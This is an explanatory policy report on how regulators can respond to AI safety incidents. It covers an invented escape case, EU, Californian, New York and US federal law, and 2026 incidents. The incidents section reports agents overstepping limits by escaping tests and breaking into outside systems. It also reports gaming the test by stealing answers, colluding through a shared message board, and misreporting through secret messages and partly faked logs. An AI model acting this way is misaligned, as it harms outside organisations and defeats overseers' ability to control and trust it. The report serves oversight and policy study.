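# Graduated regulatory responses to AI developers after a safety incident

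## What is a graduated response to an AI safety incident?

A graduated response is a set of measures, ordered from mild to severe, that a regulator can take after a company's safety failure, with rules for moving between them. In AI policy the idea applies mainly to frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models. The response usually follows a serious incident that the developer has to report, in which an AI system caused grave harm or, under some laws, could have caused it. A regulator that can only impose a fine or a ban will often find that neither fits the case.

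In an invented example, a developer is testing how well an agent can break into computers. An agent is a program built on an AI model that can carry out long tasks by itself, including writing and running code. The staff believe they have cut the test network off from the internet, but they have left one connection open. Over a weekend the agent finds it, enters the servers of a software company that has no part in the test, copies some files and knocks out a booking system for a day. The company puts its loss at $400,000. On Monday the developer's staff notice, stop the test and report the event.

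Suppose the regulator fines the developer $1 million. If the developer spends $5 billion a year on computing, the fine equals less than two hours of that spending. The open connection may still be there, the regulator has learned nothing about how the agent found it, and the software company has received nothing. The fine may also discourage other developers from reporting incidents. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) reviews incident reporting in nine safety-critical American industries and warns that a voluntary system run by a regulator will not work if the prospect of fines deters companies from using it.

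If the regulator ordered the developer to shut the model down, every customer would lose a service because of a test that had nothing to do with them. The regulator would also be acting before anyone knew whether the fault lay in the model or in the network. If it lay in the network, the next model tested there could get out the same way. Some campaigners would still favour a severe response. ControlAI, an advocacy group, proposes a regulator that could revoke a developer's licences, delete its systems and even prosecute it if its AI can escape the environment meant to hold it. The argument for this is that a model that got out once and did little damage might do a great deal the next time. This argument is serious if the evidence points to the model's own behaviour, but much weaker if the cause was a technician's mistake with a cable. Finding out which it was takes an inquiry, which is one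 of the milder measures.

### The ladder

Here is one way to order the measures by severity, with what each might mean in the invented case.

1. Information request: the regulator demands the agent's logs, the test plan and a timeline.
2. Warning: the regulator states in writing that the containment was inadequate and that a repeat will bring something heavier.
3. Corrective action plan: the developer commits to a dated list of repairs, such as a physically separate test network within 30 days.
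4. Outside audit: an independent firm checks the repairs and looks for the same weakness elsewhere in the company.
5. Bond or insurance requirement: the developer finds a third party that will pay the regulator a set sum if the repairs do not happen (a surety bond), or buys cover for damage to outsiders.
6. Provisional authorisation: the developer may go on testing or selling the model for a limited time under conditions, and the permission widens or ends according to the evidence.
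7. Suspension: tests of this kind, or use of the model altogether, stop until the regulator is satisfied.
8. Withdrawal: the model comes off the market.

The order of these steps is illustrative. An audit that opens a company's trade secrets to outsiders may burden it more than a bond with a small annual fee, and a two-week halt to one type of test is less of a burden than a year of provisional authorisation. A regulator can also combine steps, and it need not start with the lowest. For example, it might suspend the cyber tests, ask for the logs the next day and lift the suspension once a repair plan is in place.

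Other lists differ. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) simulates a market for AI models in which a regulator chooses each month between doing nothing, asking for voluntary safety pledges, publishing an advisory, mandating disclosure, commissioning an audit, imposing a financial penalty and opening an emergency investigation. Suspension is not an option. *ARC* (2026), a proposal for robots that work among vulnerable people, reaches suspension by its second step. A procedural slip is logged, a minor injury or near miss brings automatic suspension, and an injury that needs treatment brings automatic revocation. This may suit a single robot that staff can wheel out of a ward, but it is a poor fit for a model with millions of users.

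The most severe responses include withdrawal and recall. The European Commission's *Article 3*, its online text of the definitions in the EU AI Act (the EU's general law on AI), defines withdrawal as keeping a system that is still in the supply chain from reaching the market, and recall as taking a system away from organisations that already have it, or disabling it. A developer that runs its model only on its own servers can do both within hours, but one that has published the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) cannot retrieve copies that others have already downloaded.

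### Four jobs

A response to an incident may have to stop ongoing harm, find the cause, deter carelessness by the developer and its rivals, and compensate the victims. The table gives a rough judgement of which measures serve which of these purposes in a typical case, with a fine included for comparison.

| Measure | Stops continuing harm | Finds the cause | Deters carelessness | Pays victims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
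| Information request | No | Yes | A little | No |
| Warning | No | No | A little | No |
| Corrective action plan | Yes | Partly | A little | No |
| Outside audit | No | Yes | Partly | No |
| Bond | No | No | Yes | Only if its terms provide for it |
| Insurance requirement | No | Partly | Depends on the insurer | Yes |
| Provisional authorisation | Partly | Yes | Yes | No |
| Suspension | Yes | Buys time | Yes | No |
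| Withdrawal | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Fine | No | No | Depends on its size | No |

The last column is nearly empty, though discussions of enforcement often obscure this. *When AI Fails, What Works?* (2026), a taxonomy of real responses to AI incidents, puts all financial measures in one category, whether they deter harm or compensate the people affected. The difference is crucial for the software company in the example, because a fine normally goes to the state.

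The purposes of a response can also conflict. Patching the system is the quickest way to stop an agent from escaping again, but the patch may destroy the evidence of how it escaped. For high-risk systems, which include those used in recruitment and credit scoring, the AI Act requires a company to inform the authorities before it alters the system in a way that could affect a later study of the causes. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) lists software updates, overwritten training data and modified log files among such changes. Learning and deterrence conflict too. Wei and Heim found that reporting systems rarely pursue both, because the two goals tend to require opposite designs, and they suggest that governments may need separate channels. A regulator that wants candid answers to its information requests will have to decide beforehand how far it may use those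 answers to punish.

### Proportionality, penalties and conditions

Proportionality means that a measure should suit its purpose, be no stricter than necessary, and impose a burden that is reasonable relative to the harm it prevents. *Risk Reasonableness and Residual Harm under the EU AI Act* (2026) describes the Act as an attempt to reconcile this principle with precaution, the idea that governments should prevent serious or irreparable harm even when the evidence is uncertain.

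It is difficult to decide whether a response should be proportionate to the harm an incident caused or to the harm it could have caused. A warning looks about right for a loss of $400,000, but too weak given what the same agent might have done inside a hospital's network. *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (2023) takes the second view. It calls for mechanisms matched to the magnitude of the risk, and for governments that are ready to license or halt the development of exceptionally capable systems until adequate protections exist. Shortly after the incident, a regulator knows the loss but can only guess at the risk. A graduated response is practical because it lets the regulator start with a measure that fits the known facts and change it as the logs and the audit come in.

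The eight steps exclude fines because fines penalise past conduct rather than govern future conduct. To impose a fine, the regulator normally has to prove that the developer broke a rule. The amount depends on how badly the developer behaved, and the developer still owes it even if it reforms the next day. A condition on future conduct rests on evidence of risk, whether or not anyone was at fault, and should end when the risk does. *From Principles to Rules*, a 2024 proposal for regulating frontier AI, contrasts removal from the market with requirements that a regulator sets in advance, such as a licence, insurance or a safety case (a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for its use). A regulator can also impose those requirements in response to an incident, and can add a fine to any of them.

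In practice, the line between conditions and penalties is less clear. A developer that loses six months of sales to a suspension will feel punished whatever the regulator calls the order, and may well fight it as a punishment. A bond is designed to be both, since it is a condition when the developer posts it and works like a penalty if the developer later fails the duty it secures.

### Incidents, near misses and breaches of law

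Wei and Heim distinguish a hazard, which is a dangerous condition in a system, from the incidents it can lead to. They call an incident a harm event if it caused harm and a near miss if it could have but did not. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) instead reserves "AI incident" for actual harm and calls a potentially harmful event an "AI hazard". In Wei and Heim's terms, the open connection in the invented case was the hazard, the outage was a harm event, and the weekend as a whole was a near miss for anything worse.

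A safety incident can occur without a breach of law, and vice versa. A developer may have an incident after following every rule on testing, and a company that files a required report late commits a breach even if nobody is hurt. In *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, the law firm act legal says the Commission has made clear that reporting a serious incident is not an admission of wrongdoing, though the firm leaves open whether this will hold in practice. A regulator can question a developer or impose conditions on it because of an incident alone, but ordinarily needs a breach to impose a penalty.

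Article 3(49) of the EU AI Act is a good example of how a legislature draws the boundary. A serious incident is an incident or malfunction of an AI system that leads, directly or indirectly, to any of these results:

- a person's death, or serious harm to someone's health;
- a disruption of critical infrastructure that is both serious and irreversible;
- a breach of duties in Union law that protect fundamental rights;
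- serious harm to property or to the environment.

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July 2026, left this definition unchanged. The label matters because, as *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) points out, the Act expressly directs authorities to take measures such as recall only after serious incidents with high-risk systems, and lets the Commission decide how to respond to incidents with the most capable general-purpose models.

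The European Commission's draft guidance covers only high-risk systems, but it suggests how officials interpret "serious incident". Misclassifications, drops in accuracy and temporary downtime are ordinary incidents, which companies need not report. A system can cause a serious incident indirectly, for example by misreading a scan and leading a doctor to give the wrong treatment. Harm to property is serious if the owner can no longer use the property for its purpose. The amount of the loss is not decisive, though it should exceed 5 per cent of the purchase price. An infringement of fundamental rights counts only if it interferes with those rights significantly and on a large scale.

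The invented incident probably falls outside the definition on that reading. Nobody was hurt, a booking system is unlikely to be critical infrastructure, and the service came back after a day. The incident might still qualify if the copied files held personal data about a great many people.

Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, criticise definitions of this type. They observe that all four European categories require harm to have occurred, with a partial exception for fundamental rights, so a developer could see its model help someone towards a biological weapon and have nothing to report until the weapon had hurt somebody. They find much the same problem in SB 53, California's 2025 law on frontier models, except where a model deceives its own developer to get around controls. An agent that merely uses an open connection would not clearly meet that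 test. Trout (2024), in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, proposes a wider definition, which would attach liability to events that "easily could have caused" a catastrophe. Someone would then have to judge what could easily have happened, and a developer and a regulator will seldom agree on that.

### Developers that cannot pay

Bonds and insurance are on the ladder because liability law can give a company too little reason to be careful when it might cause more harm than it can pay for. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) gives the example of someone with $30,000 in assets who might cause an accident with damages of $100,000. That person will treat the prospect exactly like a liability of $30,000, because nobody can collect more than they have. Suppose the chance of the accident is one in a hundred and a $500 precaution would remove it. The precaution is worth its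 price because the expected damage is $1,000, but the person expects to lose only $300 and so won't pay for it.

Let *x* be the cost of care, *p(x)* the chance of an accident at that level of care, *L* the loss and *y* the assets of the person who may cause it. The best level of care for society minimizes *x* + *p(x)L*. A risk-neutral person who must pay for any accident instead minimizes *x* + *p(x)y*, and so takes too little care if *y* is well below *L*. They also engage in dangerous activities too often, because they don't bear the full cost. They have little reason to buy full insurance either. If the loss is $100,000 and their assets are $30,000, seven-tenths of the premium would cover the $70,000 that they could never have been made to pay.

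A frontier developer can pay damages for a $400,000 outage, but it might not be able to pay for the larger accident of which the outage may be a warning. Friedman (2025), in *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms*, cites an estimate that the coronavirus pandemic cost the United States $16 trillion, and argues that no single AI company could cover damages on that scale. The company would then have too little reason to prevent such an accident, and the victims would go largely uncompensated.

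An insurer has more money than the developer to pay for harm, and it charges the developer for the risk in advance. Shavell argued that this remedy requires the insurer to be able to observe how careful its customer is. In his model, people who must buy full cover from insurers that cannot observe their care take no care at all. A bond secures a sum before anything goes wrong, and the developer's own money stays at stake if it must repay whoever honours the bond. A regulator could instead require a minimum level of assets, but that rule shuts out smaller companies that could have paid for the harm they were likely to cause, a drawback that Shavell (2005) revisits. Each of these devices works only up to a limit. A developer with a $50 million bond, for example, is still judgment-proof for any harm above what the bond and its own assets can pay.

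## What may regulators do after an incident under current and proposed law?

As of December 2026, none of the main AI laws and bills contained the whole ladder of responses. The European Union had the widest range of powers, though many of them did not yet apply. California and New York had passed laws that rely on reports and fines, while Congress had several bills but had passed none. A regulator's powers therefore depend on where the incident happened, what kind of system caused it and, under the American laws and bills, how large the developer is. The invented case is a useful test of each regime because the agent left its test network and broke into an outside company but hurt nobody.

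### High-risk systems in the European Union

Under the AI Act, national market surveillance authorities, which enforce product safety rules, oversee high-risk AI systems, while the European Commission oversees general-purpose models through its AI Office.

Article 73 of the EU AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system to report a serious incident to the authority of the country where it happened. The provider must report as soon as it establishes that its system caused or probably caused the incident, and at the latest 15 days after learning of it. The limit is 10 days if someone has died, and 2 days for a widespread infringement or for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. A provider that doesn't yet know enough may send an incomplete report and complete it later. It must also investigate, assess the risk and take corrective action without waiting for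 an order.

The authority then has seven days to take "appropriate measures". The AI Act takes these measures from the EU's general regulation on market surveillance, which requires authorities to have a product withdrawn or recalled if it presents a serious risk and nothing else would remove that risk. So the authority must consider milder measures first.

Articles 79 and 82 set out a slower procedure. An authority that has reason to think a system presents a risk evaluates it. If the authority finds a breach, it orders the company to correct, withdraw or recall the system within a set period of no more than 15 working days. If the company does too little, the authority can restrict or ban the system. Under Article 82, it can also order measures against a high-risk system that complies with the Act but is still dangerous.

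The maximum fine for breaching a provider's main duties is €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Member states write the detailed rules on penalties, which may include warnings and other non-monetary measures.

These powers will not help soon, because Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, the July 2026 amendment known as the Omnibus, delayed the high-risk duties. They now apply from 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices. Even then, many incidents at frontier developers, such as an agent attacking computers during a test, will fall outside these powers, because a system is classed as high-risk based on its use rather than how powerful its model is.

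### General-purpose models in the European Union

Article 55 covers general-purpose models "with systemic risk", a class that the Act presumes to include any model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations. Their developers must report serious incidents and possible corrective measures to the AI Office "without undue delay". The Act gives no number of days. The Code of Practice, a voluntary document that developers can sign in order to show that they comply, fills the gap with these limits for a first report:

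- 2 days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach, such as a cyberattack or the theft of a model's weights;
- 10 days for a death;
- 15 days for serious harm to health, property or the environment, or an infringement of fundamental rights.

The developer then sends an update at least every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and a final report within 60 days after that. A company that has not signed the Code must still report under Article 55 but has to justify its own timetable. Meta refused to sign when the Code came out in 2025.

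In the invented case, a signatory would probably have five days if the break-in counted as serious. It is less clear what happens if the developer was testing a model it had never released, since the Act mainly covers models on the European market.

After a report, the Commission's options roughly escalate. It can demand documents and information. It can evaluate the model, with access to the source code if necessary, and can appoint independent experts to do so. It can then request that the developer comply with its duties, reduce the risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It can request that the developer reduce the risk only if an evaluation has raised a "serious and substantiated concern" about systemic risk across the Union.

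Before making a request, the Commission may open a "structured dialogue" with the developer. If the developer offers commitments during those talks, the Commission can make them binding and close the matter. This is the closest the Act comes to a negotiated corrective action plan. A developer that ignores a request, or refuses access for an evaluation, risks a fine of up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

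The reporting duty has applied since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce it since 2 August 2026. *Regulating AI Agents* noted that the Commission, unlike the national authorities, has no duty to act after a report. There is a case for this discretion, because the cause of a model incident can take months to establish and a seven-day deadline could force a hasty decision. But the discretion also means that a faulty recruitment tool is more certain to get an official response than a model that escapes its developer's control.

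### California, New York and Illinois

California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, requires frontier developers to report four kinds of "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services. They are:

- access to a model's weights, or theft or alteration of them, without permission, if this results in death or injury;
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about;
- loss of control of a model, if this causes death or injury;
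- a model's use of deception against its own developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke it, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

The developer has 15 days from discovering the incident to report it. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, it has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police.

The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* uses the same four categories, and it also counts stolen weights or a loss of control only if someone dies or suffers bodily injury. A developer must report much sooner, within 72 hours of learning facts that support a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred. The 24-hour rule for imminent danger is similar to California's. Reports go to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

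Neither state would hear about the invented incident, in which nobody was hurt, unless the agent had also deceived its developer.

New York and California can do little with an incident report once they receive it. New York's office must review the report and may pass it to other agencies, including the Attorney General. The office can make rules to request more information after an incident, but it cannot order the developer to repair anything, hire an auditor or stop using a model. SB 53 doesn't give California's office that power either.

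California and New York both rely on civil penalties for breaches of duties in their laws. California's maximum is $1 million per violation. New York's is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, and only the Attorney General can sue for it. In both states, large developers (those with revenue above $500 million a year) can incur these penalties for failing to report, making false statements about catastrophic risk or departing from their own published safety framework. Smaller frontier developers in New York must report incidents too, but the penalty clause names only large ones.

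New York's one licence-like provision bars a large developer from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement. The statement lists the company's owners, addresses and contacts, and has no safety conditions attached. The fine for operating without one is $1,000 a day plus any fees owed. The office keeps a register of developers but has no power under the law to remove a company from it after an incident.

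Illinois has a frontier safety law, SB 315. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) of the federal FRONTIER Act, from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, groups SB 315 with the California and New York laws as "closely related". The federal bill's preemption clause was meant to displace all three.

### The FRONTIER Act

The most detailed federal proposal is H.R. 9925, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan introduced on 23 July 2026. It would apply to any developer that trains a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, and it adds duties in two tiers above that:

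- A *large* developer has had more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over the previous three years.
- A *very large* developer has had more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in such spending over the same period.

The developer in the invented case spends $5 billion a year on computing, so it would probably be in the top tier if its revenue were high enough.

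The bill uses the same four categories of critical safety incident as the state laws but removes the requirement of death or injury from two of them. Any unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights counts, and so does any "loss of control", which the bill does not define. Deception by a model also counts without harm, as it does under the state laws. An agent that leaves its test network and breaks into another company's servers has plausibly escaped control, so the developer would have 72 hours to report it to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security. If there were an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer would have 24 hours to tell a law enforcement agency. Failing to report could cost the developer up to $1 million a day.

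#### Assessment and repair

The bill also requires each very large developer to hire an independent verification organisation, a private assessor whose license the Under Secretary grants and can revoke. After a critical safety incident, the Under Secretary may order an extra assessment, and may order another to check whether the developer has carried out earlier recommendations. The assessor has a right of access to the developer's unredacted records, systems and staff.

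The repairs themselves are on a weaker footing. Suppose an assessor concludes after an incident that its last favourable report no longer holds:

1. Within 7 days of that conclusion, it sends a supplementary report to the developer and the Under Secretary, with the corrective actions it thinks necessary.
2. Within 7 days of receiving the report, the developer describes what it has done or intends to do.
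3. Within another 7 days, the assessor gives its opinion on whether that is enough.
4. Within 21 days of receiving the report, the developer sends its response and the opinion to the Under Secretary.

If the opinion is that the repairs are inadequate, the bill does not expressly allow the Under Secretary to order better ones. Its penalties apply to missing or misleading paperwork and to refusing access.

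Regulators can also act indirectly, through developers' own safety frameworks. Large developers must comply with their frameworks, which must cover the response to critical safety incidents, and the Attorney General can ask a court for an injunction to enforce compliance. The Under Secretary sets minimum requirements for the frameworks and could use them to demand a repair plan with dates after every incident. An injunction would still have little effect if a developer's framework contained few commitments.

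Assessments would also start late. The Under Secretary has 180 days after enactment to write the licensing rules, and very large developers then have a year from the first suitable licence to hire an assessor. If the department took the full 180 days, regular assessments might not begin until a year and a half after the bill became law.

#### Emergency orders

Under the bill's strongest power, the Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a frontier model on finding an "imminent catastrophic risk". The bill defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute, in a single incident, to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The model would have to do so by helping someone make or release a weapon of mass destruction or a cyber weapon, by carrying out a cyberattack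 or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or by evading control.

The hypothetical weekend incident would have to be reported, but a $400,000 loss would be too small to justify an order by itself. But the threshold for an order concerns what may happen next, so if the logs showed that the agent had looked for ways into a power grid, the Secretary might be able to make the finding without waiting for a larger loss.

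An order must first be provisional, which requires only a preliminary determination. The Secretary must normally give the developer notice and a chance to fix the problem before issuing it, but can skip this step if the danger is too imminent to wait. A provisional order lasts at most 45 days. A final order requires a written finding with reasons and lasts 90 days. The Secretary can renew it for up to 90 days at a time, with a new finding for each renewal.

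The deadlines leave the government little time. A developer has 10 days to ask for a hearing, and the Secretary then has 30 days to hold it and decide. The Secretary can issue a final order only after that decision and only while the provisional order is in effect. If both sides use all their time, the decision comes on day 40 and the provisional order expires on day 45, which leaves five days to issue the final order. If the Secretary misses that window, the bill forbids a second provisional order on the same facts. This protects developers, but a department with few AI specialists could lose a justified order because it ran out of time.

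An order can be narrower than a shutdown. It may cover only certain users, purposes or means of access, and it may depend on whether the developer has specified safeguards in place. For example, the Secretary could forbid cyber tests except on a physically separate network. The order must include the criteria for lifting it and describe any repairs that could remove the danger. The Secretary must lift it once those criteria are met or the danger has passed, and must answer within 14 days if a developer asks for it to be lifted. Such an order resembles provisional authorisation, but the Secretary can issue one only when a catastrophe is imminent.

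Unless it provides otherwise, the order also covers modified versions of the model and any later model trained in substantial part on the original's outputs, so a developer could not escape the order by renaming its product. Breaking an order could cost $10 million per violation per day, and a person who does so wilfully could face a $1 million fine and 10 years in prison. The developer can challenge a final order in the federal district court in Washington, but filing the case does not suspend the order.

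Fathom (2026), a non-profit that promotes independent verification of AI, welcomed the bill but asked for "a fuller range of tools to act upstream", so that the government could push companies to close gaps before a catastrophe is imminent. Fathom developed the verification model on which the bill relies, so it is hardly neutral about the bill. But its criticism fits the text, which provides no ordinary order to repair between an assessor's recommendation and an emergency order.

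Another clause may narrow the options further, because it would make Section 8 the only way for any federal official, including the President, to restrict or set conditions on a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. Other agencies could still act on other grounds, such as consumer protection, but they could not create a parallel set of emergency measures.

### The AI Kill Switch Act

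Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced H.R. 9917 two days after OpenAI disclosed that an agent built on its models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), the bill would give the Department of Homeland Security 90 days after enactment to issue rules requiring companies to keep the ability to stop their systems.

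The bill covers systems trained with more than $100 million worth of computing at American cloud prices. An operator that offers such a system to others is covered only if it earned at least $500 million from the system in the previous year. Companies would have to report covered incidents within 15 days. The department could then order a slowdown or a shutdown, after consulting the Commerce Department and intelligence officials. Penalties would reach $2 million a day, or $20 million a day for defying an emergency order.

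A slowdown is a useful addition because it might let hospitals keep a model running while the developer limits what its agents can do. But the bill might not cover the kind of incident that prompted it. Broadband Breakfast points out that a covered incident must happen "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing" (red-teaming means attacking a system to find its weaknesses), and that the bill covers systems offered to third parties. The Hugging Face breach began in an internal test and involved an unreleased model. The invented incident also began in a test, so the developer could argue that it had no duty to report it.

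The exemption has a sensible purpose, because a red team's job is to make a model misbehave, and a duty to report each success would send the department too many reports of tests that worked as intended. It would be better, though, to exempt only misbehaviour that doesn't affect anyone outside the test. The FRONTIER Act has no general exemption for testing and exempts only deception that occurs in an evaluation designed to elicit it.

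### Where the bills stood in December 2026

Neither bill had become law. The House sent H.R. 9925 to the Energy and Commerce Committee and the Science Committee on the day it was introduced (LegiScan, *FRONTIER Act*, 2026). In August, the bill's co-sponsor Suhas Subramanyam was seeking new language on containing models and a committee vote on amendments in September (Kelley, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*, 2026). That month, Obernolte was still hoping for a hearing in November (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026).

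Democrats then won majorities in both chambers in the November 2026 elections, effective from January. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that Trahan was reworking the bill and might proceed without Obernolte, who had not agreed to the changes. The new version would expand incident reporting and add disclosure and audit duties for AI systems that help build their successors.

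As introduced in July, the bill would also bar states from imposing new substantive obligations on developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. Trahan's section-by-section outline of 19 November would instead preserve state laws that are more protective and displace weaker ones. Broadband Breakfast reported that no bill text had followed by late November. Under the July text, a state might be unable to require an audit after an incident, whereas the November outline would let it set stricter requirements than federal law.

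Lieu wanted Congress to pass his bill before the session ended. Any bill that fails to pass by early January 2027 lapses, and its sponsors must reintroduce it. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), a law firm's forecast, predicts pressure for frontier safety rules but calls their scope and timing uncertain under divided government. Senators had not settled on a forum for AI legislation either. Chris Van Hollen, who wanted a joint committee on AI, lost the Democratic leadership contest on 1 December to Chuck Schumer, who had taken no position on the idea.

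The main federal instrument was an accord that President Trump and the heads of leading AI companies signed in September. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026) describes it as voluntary and focused on steps such as internal and external safety audits. A company that neglected these steps after an incident would break its promise, but the breach would give regulators no power to act.

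### The regimes against the ladder

The table compares the laws and bills on the eight steps and on fines. A dash means that the text gives no express power of that kind after an incident. For the AI Kill Switch Act, it means that Broadband Breakfast's account mentions no such power. The table omits Illinois because this report's only source on its law is a mention in the FRONTIER Act's preemption clause.

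| Step | EU, high-risk systems | EU, general-purpose models | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | FRONTIER Act | AI Kill Switch Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Information | Report, then access to records | Report, then requests for information | Report | Report; rules may ask for more | Report; assessor's records on request | Report |
| Warning | Possible under national rules | Structured dialogue | — | — | Notice before an emergency order | — |
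| Corrective action | Yes, by order | Yes, by request or binding commitment | — | — | Recommended by assessor; described in emergency orders | — |
| Outside audit | Authority evaluates | Commission or its experts evaluate | — | — | Yes, for very large developers | — |
| Bond or insurance | — | — | — | — | — | — |
| Provisional authorisation | Partly, through restrictions | Partly, through restrictions | — | — | Partly, through emergency orders | Partly, through a slowdown |
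| Suspension | Yes | Yes | — | — | 45 days, then 90, renewable | Yes |
| Withdrawal | Yes | Yes | — | — | Only through renewed orders | Shutdown |
| Maximum fine | €15m or 3% of turnover | €15m or 3% of turnover | $1m per violation | $1m, then $3m | $1m a day; $10m a day for defying an order | $2m a day; $20m a day for defying an order |
| Status, December 2026 | Applies from Dec 2027 or Aug 2028 | In force | In force | From 1 Jan 2027 | In committee | In committee |

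The laws differ in what they allow between reports and fines at the low end and a stop order at the high end. The AI Kill Switch Act has little in between. California and New York also have little beyond reports and fines, and they have no stop order. The FRONTIER Act provides for outside assessment and allows emergency orders to be tailored, but it gives no clear power to order repairs when the danger is serious but not yet catastrophic. The European Union does have intermediate steps. Its weaknesses are the delay for high-risk systems and the Commission's freedom to take no action on models.

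The fines vary more than the steps regulators may take. If a large developer with $20 billion in annual revenue reported an incident 30 days late, it would owe at most $1 million in California, and the same in New York for a first violation. Under the FRONTIER Act it could owe $30 million. The maximum EU fine for breaching the duties on general-purpose models would be $600 million, but the Commission must keep any fine proportionate and would be unlikely to impose close to that amount for a late report.

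The row for bonds and insurance is empty. A regulator might try to use the existing powers to require a bond, for instance as a condition of lifting a FRONTIER Act order. The bill does let an order depend on "specified facts or circumstances", but its examples are safeguards and security measures, and a bond does not by itself make a model safer. A legislature that wants regulators to demand financial security after an incident will almost certainly have to write that power into the law.

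## How did authorities respond to the AI incidents of 2026?

In 2026, AI agents from several frontier developers escaped from tests and entered the systems of unrelated organisations. Authorities therefore faced real cases much like the invented one. By early December they had mostly asked questions, although California had also sued. The developers had made repairs and paused some of their work without waiting for orders.

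### The attack on Hugging Face

In July, OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit security flaws when some agents left the test environment and attacked Hugging Face, apparently to steal the answers to the test. Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, reports that about 1,200 agents had found a shared message board and that 700 of them joined the attack. The agents reached five customer datasets, according to the Vietnamese news report *Bang California kiện OpenAI vì vi phạm an ninh mạng* (SGGP).

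Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI saw models escaping in late May and let the evaluation run. OpenAI says it learned of the July attack only when Hugging Face told it. Hugging Face announced the breach on 16 July, and OpenAI said five days later that its own agents had caused it (Arnold and Llerena, 2026, *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*).

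OpenAI then took several voluntary steps. It restricted its research environments and paused part of its work on frontier models. On 18 August it said it had strengthened containment, extended monitoring and slowed some training while it checked whether its safeguards worked, according to Diario TI's *OpenAI pide reforzar vigilancia de modelos avanzados*. It published a technical report on 26 August and let the outside research groups METR and Redwood Research investigate.

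That investigation came closer to an outside audit than anything else in the 2026 cases, but OpenAI limited its scope. Mission Local reports that the investigators could study only the 18 days from 26 June to 13 July, which left out the warning signs in May. They also agreed not to examine how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked, how far its security had failed, or how well it had investigated and repaired the problem. A regulator would want to know these things before deciding whether to let the tests resume.

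### The other breaches

The Hugging Face attack apparently prompted Anthropic to look for similar cases. It reviewed more than 140,000 of its own test runs and found three in which its Claude models had entered the live systems of other organisations, according to Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack*. Irregular, a company that ran tests for Anthropic, had set up the test environment wrongly and left it connected to the internet, according to KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic*. The models then got into the systems through weak passwords and poorly protected services. Both a human mistake and the models' behaviour therefore contributed, and fixing the connection would have addressed only the mistake.

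Meta disclosed that its systems had also gained unauthorised access to an outside organisation, and Google disclosed breaches in its own tests. In September, Reuters linked OpenAI to a German website that agents had hijacked in May. OpenAI had not disclosed the incident.

The Australian government also learned late of an incident involving its own systems. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* summarises California's allegation that OpenAI models accessed non-public data on Australian government websites in June. An OpenAI agent had been on the portal of Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. The government heard about it in September, and a parliamentary hearing followed in October. A hearing can gather facts and embarrass a company, but the government had already lost about three months in which it might have checked its systems.

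These cases are only part of the total. OpenAI told California's Attorney General that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. SGGP, citing NBC News, reports that OpenAI had made 27 of those cases public. IBTimes UK cautions that the 80 are the company's own reports of lost control, not confirmed cyberattacks. Some may have been trivial, but the authorities could not tell which, because they had not heard of most of them.

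### California

SB 53 had been in force for half a year when the agents attacked Hugging Face, but it did not produce a report. According to Arnold and Llerena, only the category for deception by a model could apply because nobody was hurt, and it was unclear whether it did. In July, nobody outside OpenAI knew whether the agents had tried to hide their actions. The law's exception for tests of deception arguably did not apply, because OpenAI had designed the test to measure hacking skill rather than to elicit deception. Arnold and Llerena think the hardest condition to satisfy is a materially higher catastrophic risk, because the financial harm was limited.

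State officials took a firmer view at a legislative hearing on 10 August, where Jonathan Snow of the Governor's Office of Emergency Services said that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report. METR's findings came out later that month. According to Mission Local, they included secret messages between agents and activity logs that the agents had partly faked. This is much better evidence of deception than anyone outside the company had in July, though it doesn't settle the question of catastrophic risk. Under the law, a developer in effect has to decide whether an incident is reportable before anyone has done the inquiry needed to find out.

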